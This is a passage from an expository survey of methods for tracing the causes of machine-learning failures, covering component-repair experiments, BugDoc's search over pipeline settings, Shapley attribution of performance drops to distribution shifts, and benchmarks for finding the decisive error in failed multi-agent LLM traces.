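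A component may still be at fault even if repairing it alone changes nothing. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, studied an automated investor in a simulated market. One component estimated whether the market was rising, stagnant or in crisis. Its estimates were poor, but replacing them with the truth made no measurable difference to the returns. The next component, which generated possible futures, used little of this information and reproduced only 29% of the true difference between rising and crisis markets. Alzahrani therefore lists the verdict on the estimator as "unresolved".

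### Perfect repairs and real ones

The crowdworkers simulated almost perfect components, but engineers usually make only slight improvements, which can make a system worse even when a perfect component would make it better. When Wu and colleagues tried a slightly better disparity model, car detection got worse, but perfect disparities raised average precision from 39.91 to 68.06. An engineer who tested only the perfect version would have chosen to work on the disparity model, and the first real improvement would have made the system worse. Nushi and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest feeding in only some of the workers' corrections, to imitate a partial repair.

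*Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) found a similar reversal in a pipeline of four language-model steps that handles retail customers' requests. The steps rewrite the request, plan, choose a tool and write the reply. Failures fell most when a stronger model's output replaced that of the step that chooses the tool. Yoon and Kim then tried a more realistic repair, adding five examples of corrected mistakes to that step's instructions. This made the system worse with two of the three models they tested and hardly changed it with the third. The same repair worked better on the step that rewrites the request, even though replacing that step's output had helped less.

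Their explanation is that the later steps had adapted to the tool-choosing step's usual mistakes. This is plausible but unproven, since their measure of adaptation comes from the same kind of calculation as the diagnosis. Rewriting that step's instructions or giving it a better model had almost no effect, so the added examples may have been the problem.

The workers in the captioning experiment changed only what one finished component passed to the next. Nobody had to retrain anything, but this approach has another limit. The corrections can show that the detector was wrong about the blender, but not what in its training made it wrong.

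### Whether this works inside one large network

Nushi and colleagues needed components with clear boundaries and outputs that people can read and correct, such as a list of words. Kästner and colleagues point out that machine learning doesn't require dividing a system into components, and some entrants in the same captioning competition used a single model. A single large network processes the image and produces the description using long lists of numbers that a crowdworker can't correct.

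One way around this is to make the network produce something readable. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, tested four models that answer questions about images. To repair a model's perception, they gave it a description of the image written by a stronger model that hadn't seen the question. To repair its reasoning, they had the model describe the image and let the stronger model answer from that description. They counted how many of the original errors each repair corrected. On MathVista, a test meant to measure mathematical reasoning about images, repairing perception corrected more errors than repairing reasoning for all four models.

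This depends on the description containing what the model saw. To check this, the researchers had each model answer from its own description instead of the image, and average accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 points. As with the captions, both repairs can correct the same error, so the two counts don't measure each component's share of the blame.

A second approach is to examine the network's internals. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two models, LLaVA and Qwen, about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal numbers, to test whether those numbers still contained the right answer. They estimate that the right answer was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

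The probe can also be wrong, so the researchers calculated how far its mistakes could distort the result. They made the object harder to see and recorded how often the probe then reported no evidence. It did so for a fraction b of the altered images, compared with a fraction a of the originals. If the probe recognises truly missing evidence at least a fraction b of the time, then evidence was missing in at most a/b of the errors. In at least 1 − a/b of them, therefore, the evidence was present but the model didn't use it. This gives a minimum of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

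It takes an intervention to show that the model could have used an answer found inside the network. Veikherman and colleagues increased the models' attention to the part of the image containing the object. This corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found the evidence as where it had not.

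## Algorithms that search a pipeline for joint causes

A team could test every combination of repairs to three captioning components, but a pipeline with 15 settings and five possible values for each has more than 30 billion combinations. Some algorithms therefore look for joint causes without testing every combination. BugDoc, for example, picks a small number of informative runs. Another approach needs no new runs because it uses Shapley values to divide a drop in performance among changes in the data.

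### What BugDoc counts as a root cause

*BugDoc* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) treats everything someone can change in a pipeline as a parameter, including the dataset, the learning method and the version of a software library. A *pipeline instance* is one run, with a value chosen for every parameter. A short test program labels each run a success or a failure, for example by checking whether the model's score is at least 0.6. BugDoc uses only the settings and this label, and does not examine the inside of any component.

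A root cause is a combination of settings, such as "new data and a linear learner". It is *hypothetical* if at least one failed run had it and no successful run did. It is *definitive* if every possible run that has it fails, where a possible run uses only values that someone has already tried. It is *minimal* if no smaller part of it is definitive. If every run with new data and a linear learner fails, adding a third setting gives a root cause that is still definitive but not minimal.

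Unlike the counterfactual test, Lourenço and colleagues' definition requires that the failure always occur when the suspect is present. They acknowledge that removing one root cause may not help, because a second one may keep the run failing. Their definition works better for the clinic's evening patients, where either fault is enough to cause the failure and both therefore count as definitive root causes.

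Masking is harder, because BugDoc can't start without a failure, and any reasonable test program would label the clinic's masked week a success.

The causes found also depend on the score a pipeline must reach to pass. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020), a forerunner of BugDoc, examined models that assess life insurance applications. When the required accuracy was 0.4, the root causes of failure were two particular learning methods. When it was higher, the root cause was using any method other than a random forest.

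### Swapping settings one at a time

BugDoc's simplest procedure, Shortcut, starts with a failed run and a successful run that differ in every parameter. For each parameter in turn, it replaces the failed run's value with the successful run's value and reruns the pipeline. If the pipeline still fails, the original value wasn't needed for the failure, so Shortcut keeps the replacement. If the pipeline succeeds, Shortcut restores the original value. The failed run's values that remain at the end are the suspected root cause.

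Suppose a pipeline fails only when it combines new data with a linear learner, and its engineers don't know this. Besides the data and the learner, the pipeline has a third parameter, the imputation method, which fills gaps in a column with either the column's mean or its median.

| Run | Data | Imputation | Learner | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failure | new | mean | linear | fails | start here |
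| Known success | old | median | tree | succeeds | take replacements from here |
| 1 | old | mean | linear | succeeds | put the new data back |
| 2 | new | median | linear | fails | keep the median |
| 3 | new | median | tree | succeeds | put the linear learner back |

After three runs, only the new data and the linear learner are left, which is the correct pair. Engineers who stopped after the first run would have blamed the new data alone.

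Before reporting an answer, Shortcut checks the log of earlier runs. If any successful run contained the suspected combination, the answer must be wrong, and Shortcut reports nothing. Shortcut needs one run per parameter, however many values each parameter has, so a pipeline with 15 parameters needs 15 runs.

### When Shortcut blames the wrong setting

Lourenço and colleagues prove that Shortcut always finds a minimal definitive root cause if every root cause is a single setting and the two starting runs differ in every parameter. When root causes combine several settings, they prove only that the answer never contains a whole root cause plus unnecessary settings, though it may omit part of a cause.

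Suppose the same pipeline has a second fault, and also fails whenever old data is combined with mean imputation. The two starting runs give the same results as before. But now run 1, with old data, mean imputation and a linear learner, fails because of the second fault. Shortcut therefore treats the new data as irrelevant and keeps the old data. Run 2 switches to the median and succeeds, so Shortcut restores the mean. Run 3 switches to the tree and fails, so Shortcut keeps the tree. The only setting left from the original failed run is mean imputation, which had nothing to do with the original failure.

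This happened because the successful run contained half of the second fault and the failed run contained the other half. Lourenço and colleagues show that Shortcut leaves something out only when the values of the two starting runs can together make up a root cause that was not in the failed run. This can't happen if every pair of root causes shares at least two parameters and has different values for all the parameters they share. Nobody can check this condition in advance, because that requires knowing the root causes.

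Stacked Shortcut reduces the risk by repeating the procedure with several successful runs and combining the answers. These runs should differ from the failed run and from one another in every parameter. If there are at least as many successful runs as root causes, the combined answer leaves nothing out. The researchers used four successful runs in their experiments, so the search took four times as much computation.

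However, the combined answer can contain too many settings. In the example, a second successful run with archived data, constant imputation and a forest learner would lead to the correct pair. Adding this pair to the earlier mistaken answer gives new data, a linear learner and mean imputation, one more setting than it should. The order also matters, because if the archived data had come first, the log would have contained a successful run with mean imputation, and Shortcut would have rejected the mistaken answer.

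### Guessing with a decision tree

BugDoc's third procedure fits a decision tree to the log of runs. Unlike Shortcut, it can find several root causes and can express inequalities such as "a learning rate above 0.1". The tree splits the runs by their settings, and if a branch contains only failures, BugDoc treats the settings that define it as a suspected root cause. It then runs the pipeline with those settings while varying all the others. If every new run fails, BugDoc reports the settings as a root cause. If any run succeeds, it adds the new runs to the log, builds a new tree and tries again.

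In an example from the forerunner paper, one of three initial runs failed. It used a learning method called gradient boosting and version 2.0 of a library, while the two successful runs used other methods and version 1.0. The first tree linked the failure to gradient boosting. Of two new runs with gradient boosting, the one with version 2.0 failed and the one with version 1.0 succeeded. The second tree linked the failures to version 2.0, and two more runs with that version and other learning methods also failed. These four new runs were enough to rule out the learning method and identify the library version as the cause.

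The number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. In practice, BugDoc tests only a sample of the combinations that fit a suspected cause, so a "definitive" root cause is one that no sampled combination has contradicted. Lourenço and colleagues recommend the tree when there are few parameters or plenty of computing time, and one of the shortcut procedures otherwise.

The tree's answers can also be misleading about how causes combine. In a later, longer *BugDoc* paper, Lourenço, Freire and colleagues describe Data Polygamy, a pipeline that looks for statistical relationships among hundreds of datasets. BugDoc found that the pipeline crashed when its Percentage setting was below 0 or above 50. It also crashed when its Diff setting was below 0 or above 100 and Percentage was at least 0. The pipeline's developers had not known that Diff caused crashes only in combination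 with Percentage.

But the four root causes don't imply this. A negative Percentage crashes the pipeline whatever Diff is, so a Diff below 0 always goes with a crash and is a definitive root cause on its own. The condition on Percentage is probably there because the tree had already split the runs by Percentage. BugDoc shortens its explanations, but the researchers say it doesn't always reach the shortest one. The result is an overlap of two faults, each enough to crash the pipeline, though it looks like an interaction.

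### How well BugDoc finds causes, and at what cost

The researchers measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported root causes that are real and minimal. When the task is to find every root cause, recall is the share of them that the algorithm finds. When finding one root cause is enough, recall is the share of pipelines for which the algorithm finds at least one.

BugDoc's developers first ran every combination of settings on pipelines from three data-science competitions to learn the true root causes. BugDoc's decision-tree method then found at least one root cause in every pipeline and reported no false ones, although it made mistakes when allowed very few runs. On artificial pipelines with 3 to 15 parameters, BugDoc had a better balance of precision and recall than two earlier tools, Data X-Ray and Explanation Tables, which analyse a log but can't start new runs. BugDoc's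 shortcut procedures did worse when the root cause was a combination of settings than when it was a single setting.

The artificial pipelines suit BugDoc, because the researchers created their faults as combinations of settings, which is what BugDoc searches for. The real pipelines avoid this problem, but nobody knew all their true causes, so the researchers checked how well the reported causes predicted which new runs would fail. BugDoc predicted all 2,000 new runs of Data Polygamy correctly, compared with 92% for Data X-Ray and 28% for Explanation Tables. It was right 98% of the time about slowdowns in a database, where the other tools scored 70% by predicting success every time. Good predictions don't guarantee a good explanation, since BugDoc's predictions for Data Polygamy were perfect even though its account of Diff was misleading.

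One of the real pipelines trained an image generator, and each run took about ten hours. It had six parameters with five values each, so trying all 15,625 combinations one after another would take almost 18 years. A single pass of Shortcut would take two and a half days. BugDoc traced the poor images mainly to mismatches between the number of training steps and the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Neither setting was bad in itself, so this is an interaction.

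The longer paper also describes a large software company's pipeline that turned product reviews into ratings every day and failed on seven days in three months. In one chain of causes, a bad input file spoiled the ratings for 22 March, and BugDoc determined that later runs would fail if they used those ratings for comparison. The failure on 1 April came from an interaction between a new version of the rating script and old data. The new version failed when the pipeline compared its results with ratings from March, even correct ones. Searching only among recent changes would have found the new script but not the role of the old ratings.

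The search at the company was easy because only four parameters had changed between runs, but preparing for it was not. The team had to keep every input, output and script version, and build a copy of the pipeline where BugDoc could run experiments without affecting customers. Once BugDoc had identified a file as the cause, they also had to find the bad rows in it. A procedure does this by swapping in values from a good version of the file and repeatedly halving the list of suspect rows. In tests it found all the bad rows, but about 30% of the rows it flagged were fine.

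BugDoc assumes that the same settings always give the same result. Lourenço and colleagues say it may still help with intermittent failures if they happen often enough, but offer no guarantee. BugDoc also can't find a cause that isn't among its parameters.

### Dividing a drop in performance among changes in the data

Often a model does worse because the world has changed, even though the pipeline's settings are the same. The clinic's patients may have become older, for example, or older patients may have become more likely to miss appointments. Both are *distribution shifts*, meaning that the data the model is used on differs statistically from its training data. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, developed a method for calculating how much of a drop in performance comes from each shift.

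The method starts with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. If a patient's age affects their blood pressure, and both affect whether they survive, the graph splits the data into three mechanisms:

P(age, pressure, survival) = P(age) × P(pressure | age) × P(survival | age, pressure)

Each mechanism can shift without the others. This makes it possible to ask how the model would do in a hypothetical population with, say, the new ages but the old relationship between age and blood pressure. The value of a set of shifts S is

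Val(S) = average error with only the shifts in S − average error with no shifts

The remaining problem is how to divide the total among the shifts when their effects don't add up. Zhang and colleagues use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Imagine making the shifts one at a time and recording how much each one adds to the error when its turn comes. The answer depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. For n shifts, the share of shift d is

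share(d) = (1/n) × Σ [Val(S and d) − Val(S)] ÷ C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of the other shifts, |S| is the number of shifts in the set, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The shares add up to the total change in error. A shift that makes no difference gets zero, and one that reduces the error gets a negative share.

### What equal shares can hide

Suppose shift A alone lowers a model's accuracy by 2 points, shift B alone lowers it by 1, and the two together lower it by 9. If A comes first, it accounts for 2 points of the drop and B for the other 7. If B comes first, it accounts for 1 point and A for the other 8. Averaging over the two orders gives A a share of (2 + 8)/2 = 5 points and B a share of (7 + 1)/2 = 4.

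The shares add up to 9, as they should, but they give no sign that 9 − 2 − 1 = 6 of those points arise only when both shifts are present. The Shapley value gives half of these 6 points to each shift. Two shifts that cost 5 and 4 points independently would have the same shares, and so would shifts that combine in quite different ways:

| Pattern | A alone | B alone | Both | Shares of A and B | Loss left after repairing A | Loss left after repairing B |
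|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 and 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Interaction | 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 and 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Overlap with the same victims | 9 | 8 | 9 | 5 and 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Masking | 12 | 11 | 9 | 5 and 4 | 11 | 12 |

An engineer who reads "A: 5 points" will probably expect to recover 5 points by repairing A. They will be right only if the shifts are independent. With the interaction, the repair recovers 8 points. With the overlap, it recovers 1, and with masking, it makes the model 2 points worse.

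The shares are still a fair way to divide the total, but an engineer choosing a repair needs the value of each combination. When there are few shifts, the method already has to estimate all these values to calculate the shares, so publishing them too would require no extra estimation. Zhang and colleagues do notice such effects in one experiment with face images, where a minor shift received a larger share of the blame when a major one was also present.

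### Why the method needs a causal graph

The same data can support different explanations of why a model's error rose, depending on which variable influences the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts Y from X. In one version, X influences Y and the average of X changes; in the other, Y influences X and the average of Y changes. The error rises by exactly the same amount in both, but the cause is the change in X in the first version and the change in Y in the second. Observing the data generally isn't enough to tell which way the influence runs, so someone who knows the subject has to specify it.

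A good graph also keeps the list of possible causes short. If older patients arrive and age affects blood pressure, the overall distribution of blood pressure also changes. A method that looks at each variable separately will report both as causes, while one that uses the graph can attribute the change to age alone. If the graph is wrong, the method still produces shares that add up to the total, so nothing in the output reveals the mistake.

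### Estimating populations that don't exist

Nobody has data from a population with new ages and old blood pressures, so Zhang and colleagues simulate one by importance weighting. If 20% of the new patients are over 80 but only 10% of the old ones were, each old patient over 80 counts double in the average, and the others count for slightly less. To find the weights, they train classifiers to tell old records from new ones, then give higher weights to the records that look more like the new data. They don't need to retrain the model itself.

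This fails when the two populations don't overlap. If none of the old patients were over 80, there are no records from that age group to count double. The method also requires the true outcomes for both populations.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care using records from four hospitals in the American Midwest, then tested it on hospitals in the South. They had removed many older patients from the training data to create a known shift, and they used only 250 Southern patients, as a hospital might have to. The model's Brier score, the average squared gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to the difference in age.

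Next, they added older Midwestern patients to the training data and trained a new model. It performed 10.8% better in the South, and the drop in performance between the regions was 36.6% smaller. This worked better than retraining on the Southern patients alone or on both groups together. The 36.6% reduction was larger than age's share of the drop, as one would expect with an interaction. But that share describes the original model, and the repair produced a different one, so the comparison doesn't settle whether there was an interaction.

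The experiment shows that the method can point to a useful repair, but not that 29.5% is right, because the true figure is unknown. Tests with generated face images come closer to testing whether the shares are accurate. The researchers altered between one and six mechanisms at random and checked whether these received the largest shares. On average, about 90% of the mechanisms with the largest shares were ones they had altered, although this fell to 72% when they had altered two.

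Small samples are a bigger problem. In an artificial example where one shift's true share was 0.169, the typical error of the estimate was about 0.18 with 1,000 records, larger than the share itself, and about 0.04 with 50,000. The intensive-care experiment differed in many ways, but it had only 250 Southern patients, so its 29.5% probably has a wide margin of error.

In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using 53 patients from four centres. When a model moved to a new centre, they attributed 6.5% of performance to differences in how the centre made its scans and 2.6% to differences in how experts had marked the lesions. When only the expert changed, the marking mattered more, at 7.4%. This is the pattern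 one would hope for, but the 6.5% and 7.4% figures varied by about 9 points either way, and the true shares were again unknown.

### When the pipeline changes along with the world

Zhang and colleagues assume that the data records the world correctly. *BugDoc*'s company pipeline and the clinic's false zeros suggest that this assumption may often fail. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) addresses this by including the pipeline's own computations in the causal graph. If a job that adds up customers' purchases breaks and produces blanks, the graph represents the failure as a changed mechanism, just like a change in what customers buy.

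*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when an investigator confuses the two. The paper's model predicts which users of a music service will cancel their subscriptions. Users who listen less are more likely to cancel. But recorded listening can also fall because the pipeline fails to match users to their listening history and fills in zeros, which doesn't make anyone more likely to cancel.

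They simulated a change in users' behaviour, a failed match for half of the users, and both together. They then estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, without using the true outcomes. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| Method of estimation | Behaviour changes | Match fails | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the score is unchanged | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
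| Importance weighting | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Optimal transport | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting assumes that the users have changed, while optimal transport, as used here, assumes that only the records have changed. Each works well when its assumption is true, but when both the users and the records have changed, each does worse than assuming that neither has.

The top row also shows a case of masking. This row assumes the score stays the same, so its errors equal the amounts by which the score actually moved, which were 0.12 with one change, 0.09 with the other, and only 0.06 with both. The two changes must have partly cancelled out, so a team watching only the score would have been least worried when both were present.

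Zhang and colleagues' method uses the true outcomes, so it would not make quite the same mistake. It would detect that users with no recorded listening were now less likely to cancel than before. But unless its graph distinguished real listening from recorded listening, it would attribute this to a change in how users behave, and an engineer might retrain the model instead of repairing the match.

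Leest and colleagues propose copying both changes onto old data with known outcomes. They reweight the old users to resemble the current ones, then break the records in the way the pipeline broke them. This requires monitoring that shows which records the pipeline damaged. In tests with simulated faults, copying both changes generally gave better estimates than copying only one. They also estimate how much performance each repair would recover given everything else that has changed, which Shapley shares may not show.

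Other recent work also uses the Shapley value but with different requirements. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes a version that explains changes in the average of any variable but still needs a correct causal graph. *ShapShift* (2026) mentions an alternative by Feng and colleagues that only requires the user to divide the features into two groups. This is easier to apply, but the answer can be less specific.

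### Why neither method works on a frontier training run

BugDoc needs runs that take little compute, and Zhang and colleagues' method needs a causal graph and overlapping data. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable language models of its time, meets none of these requirements.

With BugDoc, every swap of a training setting would mean training another model. Shortcut's runs must happen in sequence because each starts from the result of the last. If training took two months, a search over six settings would take a year, and a real training run has far more than six. Two models trained with the same settings may also behave differently by chance, which breaks BugDoc's assumption that the same combination of settings always gives the same result.

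The Shapley method requires no new training only because the model stays fixed while the data around it changes. When a new chatbot misbehaves, the model itself has changed. Reweighting old examples shows how an existing model would do on different data, but not what model would have resulted from training on that data. Finding that out for every combination of ten changes to the training data would mean training 1,024 models. There is also no agreed causal graph for the contents of a large collection of text, and if a company adds a kind of document that the old collection lacked, there are no old examples to reweight.

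Both methods are more practical for the parts of a chatbot that engineers can change without retraining, such as the system prompt, the search tool or a serving setting. Engineers can swap these in minutes and repeat each test often enough to average out the randomness in the answers.

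## Finding the decisive error in a team of AI agents

Many deployed language models now work as agents. An agent chooses an action, such as searching the web or refunding a customer, reads the result, and chooses again until it considers the task done. In a team, one agent might plan and give instructions while others browse or write code, and they communicate through messages. A trace is the log of every message, tool call and result. Traces can be long. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) collected 62 failed runs by agents doing simulated back-office work for an online shop, which averaged 66 steps and reached 152 at the longest.

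The mistake someone notices may come many steps after the one that caused it. In the simulated shop, some box labels have an outdated printed lot number, and only the QR code is right. An agent that reads the printed number may conclude that a product recall doesn't cover the order, and nothing looks wrong until the customer gets no refund. Like the clinic's classifier, an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. Naveed and colleagues note that checking only the final answer can miss endless loops, or unsafe actions that led to a correct answer.

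Errors also persist in whatever the agents have changed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites ChainSWE, an experiment in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each repair started from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when it started from the code left by earlier repairs.

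### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can find the mistake in a failed trace. Its benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failed traces from 127 teams of agents. A program assembled most of the teams, and those teams produced 126 of the traces. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a human-designed team in which an agent called the Orchestrator directs the others.

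Each trace has a label naming the agent and the step responsible for its *decisive error*. The definition applies the counterfactual test to one step at a time. Let Z(τ) be 1 if trace τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i,t) be the trace that would result from giving agent i a correct action at step t. The candidates are then

C(τ) = {(i, t) : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0}

and the decisive error is the candidate with the smallest t. In other words, it is the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success. The word "earliest" matters because several corrections may work. In the shop, the agent could scan the QR code at the start, or check the lot number again just before deciding about the refund.

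The annotators judged what would have happened by reading the logs, without rerunning the traces. They did this in three rounds and settled doubtful cases through discussion.

The researchers tried three ways of asking a model to do the same job:

- All-at-once gives the model the whole trace and asks for the agent and the step.
- Step-by-step shows it one more step at a time and stops when the model says that the decisive error has just occurred.
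- Binary search asks which half of the trace contains the error, then repeats the question on that half.

All-at-once was best at naming the agent, while step-by-step was generally better at naming the step. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Accuracy fell as the traces got longer, especially for steps.

These scores are out of date. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One traces from 6% to 24% just by numbering the steps and adding a reminder of the annotators' guidelines. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a method with better step accuracy than its competitors on both groups of traces, but every method it compares is still much less accurate at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

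Better methods may not help much where the labels are doubtful. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One traces and considered the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the team had made several attempts at the task, each of which could have its own decisive error. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. In five, it was unclear which of two agents was to blame. For example, the Orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the 15 clear traces but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

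### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified failures by type instead of looking for the decisive step in each one. They read 150 traces closely to develop a list of 14 failure modes in three categories, then used a language model to label 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
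|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Ignoring another agent's message, not asking for clarification |
| Task verification | 24% | Stopping too early, checking the result badly |

Human annotators agreed closely on the labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88), and the language model agreed with them fairly well (0.77). But people can agree that a trace contains a bad check without knowing whether it caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Cemri and colleagues observed frequent verification failures even in successful runs. A missing check does no harm when there is no error to catch, much like the missing alerts in the Azure outages.

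The list is also incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub, and 63% were of types that matched none of the 14 modes.

### Two errors that both need correcting

Suppose someone asks a team of agents how many years apart two museums opened. The true dates are 1931 and 1968, so the correct answer is 37. At step 3, one agent reports the first date as 1913. At step 7, another agent reports the second as 1986. At step 9, a third agent subtracts one from the other and answers 73.

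| Steps corrected | Dates used | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1913 and 1986 | 73 |
| Step 3 | 1931 and 1986 | 55 |
| Step 7 | 1913 and 1968 | 55 |
| Steps 3 and 7 | 1931 and 1968 | 37 |

Neither correction is enough alone, so C(τ) is empty and the trace has no decisive error, even though two agents made obvious mistakes. The mistakes overlap, like the two separate faults that kept the clinic's evening patients from getting a phone call. An annotator who must name one step will probably choose step 3 because it came first, and an engineer who trusts that label will fix step 3 and still get a wrong answer.

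If a "correct action" can be anything that leads to the right answer, the subtraction at step 9 could be replaced with the number 37, and step 9 would be this trace's decisive error. That is worse than having no decisive error, because the agent at step 9 did its arithmetic correctly.

The definition also selects only the earliest error when correcting any one of several would fix the answer. Suppose only the first date is wrong, and an agent whose job is to check the dates approves it. Correcting either the date or the check would fix the answer, but the label records only the date because that error came first. Errors that cancel out don't appear in the benchmark. If both dates are ten years too late, the answer is still 37, so the trace counts as a success. The definition works best for a chain of errors, where correcting the first prevents the later ones.

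One could revise the definition so that, if no single correction is enough, the decisive error is the one whose correction reduces failure most. In the table above, steps 3 and 7 would tie. But in a real rerun, the later agents act again and may do better. If the second agent gets its date right 40% of the time, correcting step 3 produces the right answer 40% of the time, while correcting step 7 never does, because the wrong first date is already in the trace. Step 3 would therefore be the decisive error under the revised definition, but only because a rerun from there lets the second agent try again.

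### Rerunning a trace with one step changed

Many methods for finding the decisive error still only read the trace. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for example, uses the counterfactual definition but has a model reason about the correction instead of making it. Rerunning the system with the correction can show whether the model's reasoning was right.

Ma and colleagues' method, DoVer, divides a trace into attempts, starting a new one whenever the agents make a new plan. For each attempt, a language model proposes a faulty step and rewrites the plan or instruction there. The agents then continue from that point three times. These reruns succeeded 17.6% of the time on tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on a set of easier research questions, and 49% on mathematics problems that a different team of agents had failed.

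The reruns also showed that some diagnoses were wrong. In one trace, the model claimed that the browsing agent had failed to find a file that it had already opened. The agents followed the new instruction to open the file and failed again. But on the Who&When tasks, about 60% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't or didn't carry out the edited instruction.

Some of the inconclusive cases may have two faults that both need repair. DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one page. After the researchers added such a tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer's edits could solve three cases where they had failed before. These cases needed both repairs if the new tools alone would not have solved them. The missing tool is not a step in the trace, so a label that names a step cannot identify it.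 The same is true of the ambiguous instructions, unreliable tests and broken environments that, according to *Verifying the Verifiers*, can make an agent fail through no fault of its own.

DoVer's success rates include any reruns that would have succeeded without the edit, since agents don't behave the same way every time. Canale and Soulis correct for this with a placebo, a rerun from the same point with the agent's original action:

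causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

They calculate each rate from five reruns. The model making the diagnosis sees the whole failed trace and may replace one action, but it can't pass advice to the agent, which then continues alone. The researchers kept only failures where the placebo succeeded at most 20% of the time. (The average was 3.5%.)

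Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 recent models, with a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. This score isn't directly comparable with the 14.2%, because causal repair gives credit for any action that rescues the run, whether or not it corrects the earliest error. Every model failed to repair the same five of the 62 failures, perhaps because these needed two corrections or because every model missed the one correction that would have worked.

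A rerun also exposes guesses that happen to match the labels. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step is right 67–96% of the time on some existing benchmarks. In the simulated shop, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step cost it 17.1 points. By then, the agent may already have sent a refund or cancelled an order, which it can't undo. (The trick wouldn't work well on Who&When, where, as *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) found, the decisive errors tend to come early.)

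Models repair failed runs much better in hindsight than while the runs are happening. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing a run that it knew had failed. When it had to watch runs as they happened and decide whether to step in, it scored 14.5 points lower on the same runs and ranked last of five models.

### Whether the rerun matches the original

A rerun is only informative if it starts from a situation the agents were actually in. If a shop's agent has already issued a refund, correcting the conversation record doesn't return the money. A rerun with the corrected record and the money still missing tests a situation that may never occur, so the investigator has to restore the shop's accounts as well as the messages.

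Copies restored from a saved state can all behave the same way and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls would fail. Saving this position too removed the differences.

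An investigator who only compared the copies with one another would have missed the problem. The problem may not matter much in practice, since the final grade never changed and a fixed script replaced the language model. Still, the researchers found no report of how well reruns matched the original for any of the earlier replay methods they examined. Canale and Soulis do check that a rerun reproduces every recorded result exactly before they change anything, which is easier in their simulated shop because nothing there happens at random. An exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on another company's servers, and the investigator then has to compare success rates over many reruns.

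### Benchmarks with more than one cause

*Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to Who&When, has 12,326 failed traces. Its creators replayed a successful run up to a chosen step and inserted an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept the result only if the run then failed. The labels are more reliable than an annotator's guess because each failed run can be compared with a successful one. But each failure has only one deliberately inserted error, so the dataset can't test whether a model can find two. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some traces still have several acceptable answers.

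Other benchmarks allow several causes. Aegis-Bench contains 24,843 inserted errors in 9,533 failed traces, or about 2.6 per trace. In TRAIL, which *CatchBench* (2026) describes, people marked 841 errors in 148 traces, nearly six per trace. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) requires a set of plausible steps, with a reason for each, and compares the set with experts' judgements.

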